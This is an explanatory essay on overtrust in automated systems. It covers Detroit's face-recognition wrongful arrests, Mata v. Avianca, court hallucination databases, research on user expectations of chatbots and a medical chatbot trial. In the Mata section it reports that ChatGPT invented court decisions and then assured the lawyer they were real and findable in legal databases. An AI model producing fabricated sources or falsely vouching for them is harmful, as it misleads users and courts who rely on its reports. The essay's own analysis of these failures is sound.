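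Some systems display every photo above a threshold score, and others display a fixed number of the closest ones. In *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), published by the American Civil Liberties Union, a Michigan State Police examiner testifies that each of the two programs searching the state's photos returned either 243 candidates or none. A program can return 243 candidates even when the right person isn't in the database, in which case all of them are wrong, including the one ranked first.

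### A hundred false matches from one search

Suppose a system with a threshold wrongly matches two different people in only one of every 100,000 comparisons. Its seller could truthfully say that it is right about 99.999% of such pairs. But one search of a database with 10 million photos makes 10 million comparisons:

expected false matches = number of photos × false match rate = 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

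If the right person is in the database and the system finds him, he is one of about 101 matches, so precision is about 1%. If he isn't in the database, precision is zero. As in disease screening, precision is low because the base rate is low, and here at most one person in the database is the right one. Even with a false match rate of one in 10 million, a search would still have about a 63% chance of returning at least one false match, assuming the comparisons are independent. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but, as usual, increase misses.

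Published accuracy figures for face recognition usually come from easier conditions than police searches. According to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*, the leading programs were more than 99% accurate in tests by the US standards institute NIST, which matched high-quality head shots with other frontal photos. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, guessed that the technology used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), from a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Detroit, quotes his remark. Both figures could be right, because a system that nearly always finds someone from a good photo can still usually give police a wrong name when they search with a bad photo for a man who isn't in the database.

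Poor light, low resolution, a hat and a face turned away all remove details that the model needs and make the human examiner's job harder. Coulson testified that she usually compares a clear probe image with about the first 25 candidates, but goes up to about 150 when the image is poor, so she has to rule out more strangers using less detail.

False matches are also more common for some groups than for others. In a 2019 report that the complaint quotes, NIST found the highest rates among West African, East African and East Asian people and the lowest among Eastern Europeans, and rates differed by up to a factor of 100 between countries. In a database of a million photos of people from one group, a false match rate of one in 100,000 produces about ten false matches per search, and a rate ten times higher produces about 100.

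According to the complaint, Black people are also up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. NIST's factor of 100 comes from comparing countries, and the differences vary by program. Developers have since replaced many of the programs that NIST tested, so the 2019 figures do not describe a particular product today. NIST also used only good photographs, so it did not measure the differences for surveillance images.

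### Ninth on one list and missing from the other

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security camera filmed him from above, with the cap shadowing his face. Five months later, a Detroit detective requested a face search, and the request went to the state police. They rated the image submitted for the search "poor", according to *Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (Tarrant, 2023). Lawyers for a man wrongly arrested for the theft paid Tarrant, a former assistant police chief, for his opinion.

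Coulson ran the search and got two lists of 243 candidates. Robert Williams, a Black man, was ninth on one list and missing from the other. Coulson knew this but did not act on it, and no rule required her to. She compared Williams's nose, lips, ears and other features with the thief's and found them similar enough to propose him as a lead. She did not check whether his licence photo was current. It had expired, and according to the complaint, his newer photo was also on file but had not come up as a likely match.

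Coulson then sent the proposed match, without the lists or her notes, to a senior colleague, who reviewed it and agreed with her. The report sent to Detroit stated in capital letters that it was neither a positive identification nor probable cause to arrest. Probable cause, the American legal standard for an arrest, means enough facts for a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed the crime.

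### A witness who had only watched the video

Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019, about four weeks after he became a detective. He testified that the file held little more than the face match and the answer key to a photo line-up (ACLU, 2024). He decided this was not enough for a warrant and went to the shop to get statements and the video.

A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to send its staff to court, so it asked Bussa to use Katherine Johnston, who worked for its security contractor, as the witness. Bussa had never done this before and asked a lieutenant, who told him to call the prosecutor's office. He testified that a prosecutor approved the idea, though he could not remember exactly what he had told her.

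Johnston had never seen the thief in person. She had watched the same video the police had, and she knew that a face search had already produced a suspect. On 30 July she compared six photographs with a still from the video and picked Williams. Bussa testified that he sat at the far end of the room and kept silent, but according to the complaint he was a few feet away.

Bussa requested a warrant the same day, writing that facial recognition had come back with a "hit" for Williams but not making clear that Johnston had not been in the shop. A prosecutor and a magistrate approved the request. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his family, and he spent about 30 hours in jail. When two investigators showed him the still, he held it up beside his face, and they realised he was the wrong man. Prosecutors dismissed the case two weeks after the arrest.

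According to the complaint, Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. Police arrested him without first asking where he had been at that time.

### Checking the same resemblance again

At least five people looked at the match or the evidence built on it before the arrest.

| Who checked | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| State police examiner | Two lists of faces that resembled the thief's | Any evidence of where Williams had been |
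| Peer reviewer | The proposed match | The other candidates, and the fact that Williams was missing from one list |
| Johnston | Six photos and a still from the video | Any memory of seeing the thief in person |
| Prosecutor and magistrate | A request citing a "hit" and a line-up identification | A clear statement that Johnston had not been in the shop |

The approvals all depended on Williams's resemblance to the man in the video, though each looked like further evidence against him. The software had put him on the list because of that resemblance, so it was no surprise that Johnston saw it too.

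How much a line-up adds depends on how often the witness would pick the suspect if he were innocent:

odds of guilt afterwards = odds before × (chance of a pick if guilty ÷ chance of a pick if innocent)

Suppose the suspect is one of 101 equally likely matches, so the probability that he is guilty is about 1%, and a witness would pick him from a six-man line-up 90% of the time if he is guilty. If an innocent suspect would look no more like the thief than the other five men do, she would pick him one time in six, and her choice raises the probability of guilt to about 5%. But if the suspect is in the line-up because he looks like the thief, she might pick him 80% of the time even if he is innocent, and the probability stays at about 1%. These figures are invented, but they show that even a fair line-up could not have turned such a weak match into good evidence.

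People are also worse at comparing faces than a confident identification suggests. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, David White and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of candidates from a system for screening passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

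A comparison is even less independent when the reviewer has seen somebody else's verdict. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), Fysh and Bindemann showed people pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or different people, and accuracy fell when the label was wrong. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin found that such labels changed how similar two faces had to look before people called them a match, but did not make people worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. The effect was the same whether people thought the label came from a computer or a human, so it may also apply to a reviewer who receives a colleague's proposed match.

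### What the officers believed

Bussa did not think that a face match was proof. He testified that he could not use the report as probable cause, although he did not recall reading the report's warning when he first received the report. He believed that putting Williams's photo in a line-up was the further investigation that the warning called for. He generally asked for a warrant once he had a match and a witness identification, a practice he had learned from other detectives. The department had given him no training when he became a detective. So his mistake was to treat the line-up as independent evidence. A warning that the software could be wrong did not correct this, because he thought he had checked the match.

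Bussa treated another case in much the same way. A victim had said the suspect was a former student, possibly named Terry. Bussa trusted the victim's choice in a photo line-up more than this uncertain name, and left the name out of the warrant request.

Other people in the department misunderstood the search itself. Tarrant cites the testimony of a crime analyst who did not know what the similarity score meant. When asked why he sent detectives only one candidate, the analyst said that doing otherwise was "not how it works". The manager of the analysts' unit had to ask the state police about a score of 663 and learned that it was out of 1,000. In 2017 a sergeant asked how accurate his match was and was told that the man had been in the "top scoring row". That did not answer his question, because a place in the top row shows only that the other candidates scored lower.

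Coulson was more careful. When a lawyer said that her search had "identified" Williams, she objected to the word. She called a lead a "viable candidate" whom police should investigate further, and agreed that the lead could be the wrong person. Johnston showed none of this caution when she wrote to another police force in January 2020. According to Tarrant, she described Williams as a repeat offender responsible for thefts worth $15,000.

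### The case for face searches

Police can reasonably answer that a false lead does little harm if they check it properly. A phone call about an alibi is far less serious than an arrest, and without the search there may be no lead at all. Bussa used face searches to investigate a stolen doorbell and a $7.98 purchase made with someone else's card number. When the searches found nobody and he had no other leads, he made the cases inactive. He called it a setback when the department stopped allowing searches for lesser crimes.

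Face searches have also helped in serious cases. In 2018, police in Maryland used one to identify the man who had shot and killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper. They already had him in custody, so they could take a clear photograph and needed only his name. Searching with a shadowy video still of a stranger is much harder, so this success is weak evidence that such searches work.

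Craig blamed the detective, Bussa, for Williams's arrest, calling the investigation "sloppy". He was right that ordinary police work could have prevented the arrest. But the department was also at fault, because it had let detectives request face recognition searches for months without any rules on how to use the results.

### Detroit's new rules

Detroit settled the lawsuit in June 2024 without admitting liability. It paid Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). Under the agreement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), police may no longer arrest someone or request a warrant based only on a face match and a line-up. They need other reliable evidence, such as phone location data or DNA.

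Police also need an independent reason to put someone in a line-up after a face match. The witness must have seen the crime, and nobody may tell her about the match. The officer running the line-up must not know which person is the suspect. Reports on a match must describe the faults of the probe image, give the date of the matching photo and list any other photos of the same person in the database. In Williams's case, such a list would have drawn attention to his newer licence photo. The reports must also warn that every result is false if the person in the probe image has no photo in the database.

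The agreement required Detroit to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches since 2017, and the court can enforce it until June 2028.

Requiring other evidence matters more than requiring more people to approve the match. The police department told Michigan Public that it had introduced "three independent sign offs" after Williams's arrest (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). But three people who approve the same resemblance are still relying on one piece of evidence. In February 2023, with that policy in force, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. A face search had matched her old mugshot, and the victim had then picked her from a photo line-up.

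### Other arrests

Williams's wrongful arrest was the first of this kind to come to light in the United States, according to the ACLU's *Michigan Father Sues Detroit Police Department for Wrongful Arrest*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* describes an earlier case, in July 2019, when Detroit police wrongfully arrested another man after a face recognition search using a distorted still from a phone video. He spent more than two days in jail.

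All three people known to have been wrongfully arrested in Detroit after a face match were Black, as the ACLU of Michigan notes. That fits NIST's findings but adds little evidence for them. About three quarters of the city's residents are Black, so this result would not be surprising even if the software made errors equally often for everyone.

The problem extends beyond Detroit. *Arrested by AI* (2025), a *Washington Post* investigation, examined 23 police departments with detailed records of their face searches. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", which is more direct evidence of overtrust than anything in Bussa's testimony. The *Post* counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that count,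 because most departments do not have to disclose when they use face searches.

In August 2025 the *New York Times* reported that police in New York had arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a face search listed him as a possible match and the victim picked him from a photo line-up. Unlike Johnston, she had seen the offender in person, but she had described a man about 20 centimetres shorter than Williams. In March 2026, news organisations reported that Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, had spent more than five months in jail over bank frauds in North Dakota after police there relied on a face search. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee when the frauds took place.

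## Lawyers who took a chatbot for a search engine

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer who had cited nonexistent court decisions from a chatbot had to explain under oath what he had thought the chatbot was. There is no similar record of what the hospitals that adopted the sepsis alarm had expected of it.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year limit set by a treaty, the Montreal Convention. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had suspended that limit. He had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and this was a question of federal law. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes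 what followed.

### What Schwartz believed

Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from his college-aged children and from articles, but had never used it for work. In a sworn statement, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, he wrote that he had thought it was "a highly sophisticated search engine" that gave answers in ordinary language based on public information.

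His prompts fit that description. He first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and got a general answer that cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, and later for more cases, and got citations that looked genuine. When he asked for the full decisions, he got short excerpts and assumed the program was picking out the passages relevant to his search.

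Schwartz was not admitted to the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of them. The court could not find several either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz found two of the decisions in his firm's research service. He went back to ChatGPT for six others, all of them invented, and the firm submitted the partial texts that ChatGPT produced.

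One of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over a man's death and becomes another man's claim that an airline turned him away from an overbooked flight. Judge Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another decision cites itself as a precedent.

Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* elsewhere but could not find it. He testified that he thought ChatGPT was "finding that case somewhere" and that the decision might be unpublished or hard to get. This seemed reasonable because he mistook ChatGPT for a search engine, which can return only documents that exist.

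Schwartz had an obvious motive to plead ignorance, and Castel did not accept everything he said. Schwartz claimed that in early May, after Avianca and the court had both failed to find the cases, he still could not imagine that they were invented. Castel rejected this and concluded that by late April Schwartz knew it was highly probable that *Varghese* did not exist and had avoided finding out. But Schwartz's account of what he first believed is credible. His prompts support it, and a lawyer who knew from the start that the cases were invented would have had little to gain by citing them to an opponent who was sure to look them up.

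### Asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases.

He gave two accounts of this exchange. In May he wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggests the answer had reassured him before he submitted the cases. In June he wrote that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith, and it also leaves unclear whether the chatbot's assurance ever misled him.

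Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge named as the author of an invented decision. Fortune (2023) reports that a lawyer for the firm had blamed "carelessness, not bad faith". Castel disagreed, mostly because of what Schwartz and LoDuca did after Avianca questioned the decisions. Schwartz had claimed that ChatGPT only supplemented his research, although he had done almost no other research. LoDuca had asked for more time by saying that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not improper, and that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem early.

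### Why a false citation looks like a true one

A language model without a search tool composes its answer piece by piece. It calculates how probable each possible next piece is, given the text so far, then adds one of the likelier pieces and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | question) = P(piece 1 | question) × P(piece 2 | question, piece 1) × …

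No step in this calculation looks up whether a decision exists. A model can often cite a famous decision correctly, because its training texts mention the decision so many times that the right citation is also the most likely one. When the training texts contain little or nothing on a point, the model can still produce text in the usual form of a citation.

ChatGPT cited *Varghese* as "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", meaning a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, on page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. The volume exists, but that page falls within a different case. Castel's order shows what is printed at the pages cited for the three invented federal decisions.

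| Invented decision | Court and year in the false citation | Real decision at that place |
|---|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* | Eleventh Circuit, 2019 | *J.D. v. Azar*, D.C. Circuit, 2019 |
| *Miller v. United Airlines* | Second Circuit, 1999 | *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, Third Circuit, 1999 |
| *Petersen v. Iran Air* | District of Columbia, 2012 | *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, District of Columbia, 2012 |

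The year is right in all three. *Varghese* contains further false citations, and Castel gives the real decision and its year for five of them. The year is right in those five too, and the court is right in four of the eight citations. The model had evidently learned which volumes belong to which years, so a lawyer who knew the reports well could have checked the volume against the year and found nothing wrong.

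Schwartz's questions also made invented cases more likely. He asked for federal decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, and Avianca's lawyers pointed out that he had cited no existing decision that said so. A search of a legal database can return no results. ChatGPT could have replied that it knew of no such case, but it was more likely to answer a request for cases with a list of them. The two real decisions that Schwartz found did not support his argument.

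When asked to confirm a citation, the model generates its answer the same way it generated the citation. Its input now includes the earlier conversation, which describes *Varghese* in detail and treats it as real, so "yes" is a likely answer. If a chatbot is about as likely to call an invented case real as a genuine one, its answer is almost no evidence that the case exists. The Detroit police made a similar mistake when they used a line-up to check a face match.

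Many chatbots can now search the web, and legal research products retrieve documents from a database before the model writes, so the user has sources to open and read. But the model still composes the answer, and it may misquote a real decision or cite one that does not exist. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that these legal products hallucinated (produced false or invented content) at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer versions may do better, but the problem persists. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI product.

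### How common the belief is

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults about AI and asked them what a chatbot does when it responds to a prompt. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the published data.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
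| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A human in the background writes each answer | 6% |

Each person apparently chose one answer, since the shares add up to 100%. Regular users did no better than others, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing word prediction. On another question, a third of respondents thought AI systems learn to write from rules written by programmers.

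The 45% probably overstates how many people shared Schwartz's mistake. By the time of the poll, some chatbots could search the web, and none of the four answers describes a program that finds pages and then writes a reply from them. Someone who had seen a chatbot list its sources could reasonably pick the first answer. That answer is still wrong, because these chatbots do not copy a finished answer out of a database, but it is much closer to the truth for them than for the version of ChatGPT that Schwartz used.

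Mishra also reports that only 51% knew what "hallucination" means in AI, and concludes that half the public does not know that AI can make things up. That goes too far. The 21% of all respondents who thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, for example, did not know the term, but they may still have known that chatbots get things wrong. Mishra suspects that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database trust them too much. That is plausible, and Schwartz is an example, but Mishra's figures do not compare how much people with different beliefs trust a chatbot or how often they check its answers.

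*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 on how far they trusted information from various sources. Each person answered questions on two of six topics, so roughly 670 people rated legal information. Of these, 69% trusted LLMs at least somewhat, including 19% who trusted them very much. Respondents trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than LLMs, and newspapers, television and social media less.

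The gap between search and LLMs suggests that many people do not see a chatbot as just another search engine. Trusting one "somewhat" is not necessarily a mistake, since a person can do that and still look up a citation. Regular users' odds of trusting LLMs were three to four and a half times those of other people. They may have learned to trust chatbots by using them, or they may use them because they already trusted them. The survey probably overstates trust among the whole population, because its participants came from a website where people sign up for studies. About 93% of them had used an LLM, compared with 58% of the British public in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC.

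In 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, mainly to search for information, according to Search Engine Journal. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 1,501 American adults polled in May 2026 said they had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. That is sensible for a recipe, but the published figure does not separate recipes from riskier subjects such as medicines.

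Interviews can show what people picture when they use a chatbot, which a question with four fixed answers cannot. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people went through the steps of booking a hotel with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini, then drew where their data went. Some saw the chatbot as a representative of the company that made it. Participants had a simpler picture of ChatGPT, which passed the booking to another company's service, than of Gemini, which used Google's own. They also trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more, although people usually trust outside companies less. The study was about privacy rather than truth, but it is some evidence that a person's idea of how a chatbot works affects how far they trust it. In earlier interviews cited in the paper, Zhang and colleagues found that users had three different ideas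 of how ChatGPT produces a response.

### More than 2,000 decisions

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on content invented by AI, usually false citations, and a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. The count was 116 in late May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 712 that December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). It reached 1,455 in May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October.

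By these figures, the database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day in 2026. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking citations more often. The count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves account for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

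Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* looks more closely at 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Of the firms involved, 90% were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. The paper does not report what share of all court filings such firms produce, so the figure cannot show that they are more careless than large firms. But a large firm is less likely to have Schwartz's problem, a research subscription that did not cover the question.

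Most penalties are modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the entries involving American lawyers, and the median was $3,000. The largest was about $110,000, in an Oregon case where the court found that lawyers had deleted the invented decisions from a filing but left in the legal claims that rested on them. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the filing.

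Chatbots can invent testimony as well as court decisions. In 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer who had used ChatGPT in a murder appeal, where it had invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. In August a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports.

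### Ignorance or haste

When the Mata case became news in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison hoped the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later he called this hope naive. The count of such filings has risen, but that could happen even if lawyers had become more careful. If ten times as many lawyers use chatbots and the share who file invented cases falls by half, five times as many lawyers will file them.

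Some lawyers still did not know that AI tools can produce inaccurate results. Pfefferkorn writes that this was true in many of her 114 cases. Her evidence is largely what lawyers told courts when they faced a penalty, and they had reason to claim ignorance rather than admit indifference. But that excuse has become less attractive since the American Bar Association issued a formal warning in July 2024, because a lawyer who claims ignorance now also admits to having missed the warning.

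Other lawyers seem to have been in a hurry. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, illness, family duties and unreliable colleagues, which led to mistakes in court filings long before chatbots existed. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for the errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

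Lawyers at a firm may also miss a warning that the firm itself has published. Lyon's *Fake Cases Real Consequences* (2023), on the website of the American law firm Goldberg Segalla, explains that Schwartz wrongly believed ChatGPT was a search engine. The firm later appeared in Pfefferkorn's sample. Whoever prepared the filing may never have read the article, or may have read it and still not checked the citations. Participants in the chatbot experiments also followed wrong answers after the researchers had warned them.

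A lawyer who knows that ChatGPT invents cases may still assume that a product sold to lawyers does not. Vaquill found roughly 30 to 40 entries that name such a product, compared with about 57 that name ChatGPT or a GPT model. This assumption is closer to the truth than Schwartz's, because these products do search real databases, but it can lead to the same unchecked citation.

Ignorance as complete as Schwartz's is probably much rarer among lawyers now than in 2023, and haste and misplaced trust in legal products probably explain more of the recent cases. The court records don't show how many cases each cause explains. About four fifths of the database's entries involving American lawyers don't identify the tool, let alone what the lawyer thought it did. Ignorance remains a likelier explanation when people represent themselves. They have had no professional training on the subject, and many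 use a free chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer. They could check a citation on a free case-law website as easily as Schwartz could have, but they would first have to suspect that the case might not exist.

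## Chatbot test scores and what users get from chatbots

Steven Schwartz first asked ChatGPT for a legal argument and then for court decisions, which is a different task. Most people who use a chatbot do the same. They cannot test it on everything beforehand, so they see a few answers and guess what else it can do. Test scores do not reflect these guesses, because someone else chooses the test questions.

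### Two ways to average the same answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, express the difference in two formulas. The first is the usual score on a benchmark:

benchmark performance = sum over all questions x of p(x) × t(x)

Here t(x) is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not, and p(x) is the share of the benchmark that the question makes up. These shares are the same for every model. In the second formula, people choose the questions:

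performance in use = sum over all questions x of h(x | f) × t(x)

The term h(x | f) is the share of the questions people give to model f that are question x. It depends on the model because people give a model the work they think it can do. A model that is at least as good as another on every question can never score lower on a benchmark, but it can do worse in use if people give it harder questions.

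Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Both can do arithmetic but not single-variable calculus. The second can also do multivariable calculus, which students learn after single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions on each of the three subjects.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | right | right |
| Single-variable calculus | wrong | wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | wrong | right |
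| Benchmark score on all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
| What the user gives it | arithmetic only | all 300 questions |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

The user of model 1 notices that it can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that, while the user of model 2 sees it solve multivariable problems, concludes that it can do mathematics in general, and gives it every mathematics problem.

Vafa and colleagues count model 2 as worse in use because its average error is higher, but its user may still be better off. She gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, instead of 100 right answers and 200 problems she has to solve herself or leave unsolved. If she can't tell which answers are wrong, model 2 is worse for her only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, which is certainly the case for bridge calculations but may not be for practice problems.

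They also prove that some choice of questions reverses the ranking of any two such models, unless one of them gets everything right or everything wrong. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof only has to imagine users who give the weaker model only questions it can answer and the stronger one only questions it can't. Experiments are needed to show whether real people do anything similar.

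### What people expect after one answer

Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for the way people extend what they have seen to other questions. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′.

To measure it, they ran an online survey. Respondents estimated how likely an LLM was to answer one question correctly, then saw an LLM's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, literature and logic.

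People did not revise their estimate for most pairs of questions picked at random. The team therefore trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to find pairs that would lead people to revise, and used more of those as the survey went on. It predicted these revisions well, with an AUC of 0.81 on new pairs, so people's guesses follow a pattern. According to its predictions, people are more likely to revise their expectations after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For instance, if an LLM fails a basic question about colours, people may also expect less of it in chemistry, while a right answer to the same question makes little difference.

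The team then tested how well such expectations matched the actual answers of eight LLMs. It used BERT's predictions of what people would expect, and scored each question as follows:

score = b if the model is right, and α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

The number α sets how much more a question counts when the model gets it wrong. Someone who thinks a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good should use the model only when they are at least 99% confident that it will answer correctly, so α = 99 corresponds to a threshold of 99%. Vafa and colleagues scaled the totals from 0 to 1, with higher scores for a better match. These are the results for the largest model and one of the smallest.

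| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.379 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences, because people become overconfident about them. But GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 90% threshold and came last only at 99%, where all eight scores were within 0.013 of one another.

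At that threshold, the score also depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and it is scaled so that the number of those questions doesn't affect it. The result means that people would have been a little over 60% confident in GPT-4 on the questions it failed, and almost equally confident in Alpaca on the questions Alpaca failed. GPT-4 failed fewer questions, so the result doesn't mean that its users would receive more wrong answers.

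The individual cases are more convincing. People who saw Meta's Llama-2 correctly work out a quantity in an economics problem expected it to do better at arithmetic, but it then got a simple sum wrong. In another case, it correctly tracked which position a footballer called Claire was playing after several swaps, but failed on a nearly identical question about her teammate Alice.

All eight models are now old, and current ones would answer most of these benchmark questions correctly. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that people's expectations may have changed too. The respondents also saw only one answer from an unnamed model, while a regular user has seen hundreds from the same chatbot. That experience could correct false expectations, or strengthen them if the user rarely notices errors.

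### Ten medical scenarios

An Oxford-led trial tested how much a chatbot's medical ability helps the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults in groups that resembled the national population. Each person received one or two of ten written scenarios, such as one in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends.

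Participants had to imagine they were the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it answers. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most chose a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. The control group's 47% in the table comes from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

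| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were worse than people without one at naming a relevant condition, and no better at choosing the level of care. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

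The comparison with the models alone is slightly unfair to the participants. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of being correct, and participants named only 1.33 on average. But that can hardly explain a gap of 60 percentage points, and it doesn't affect the comparison with the control group.

On their own, the models were much worse at advising on the level of care than at diagnosing. Llama 3 recommended the right level in only 48.8% of cases, and its difference from the people who used it could be due to chance. Even someone who followed a chatbot's advice exactly would often have chosen the wrong level of care.

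In the university's announcement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Rebecca Payne, a family doctor and one of the researchers, warns that asking an LLM about symptoms can be dangerous. The trial partly supports this, since the chatbots sometimes gave dangerous advice. But people who used other sources chose the wrong level of care just as often, so the trial does not show that patients would be safer going back to search engines.

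### Where the right answer went missing

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions that the chatbots had mentioned, which shows roughly where the right answers were lost. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases when they received the full scenario. They named one in about 69 of 100 conversations with participants, and at most 34 or 35 of 100 participants included one in their final answer.

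The first loss occurred partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Doctors question patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, but these chatbots did not reliably ask such questions.

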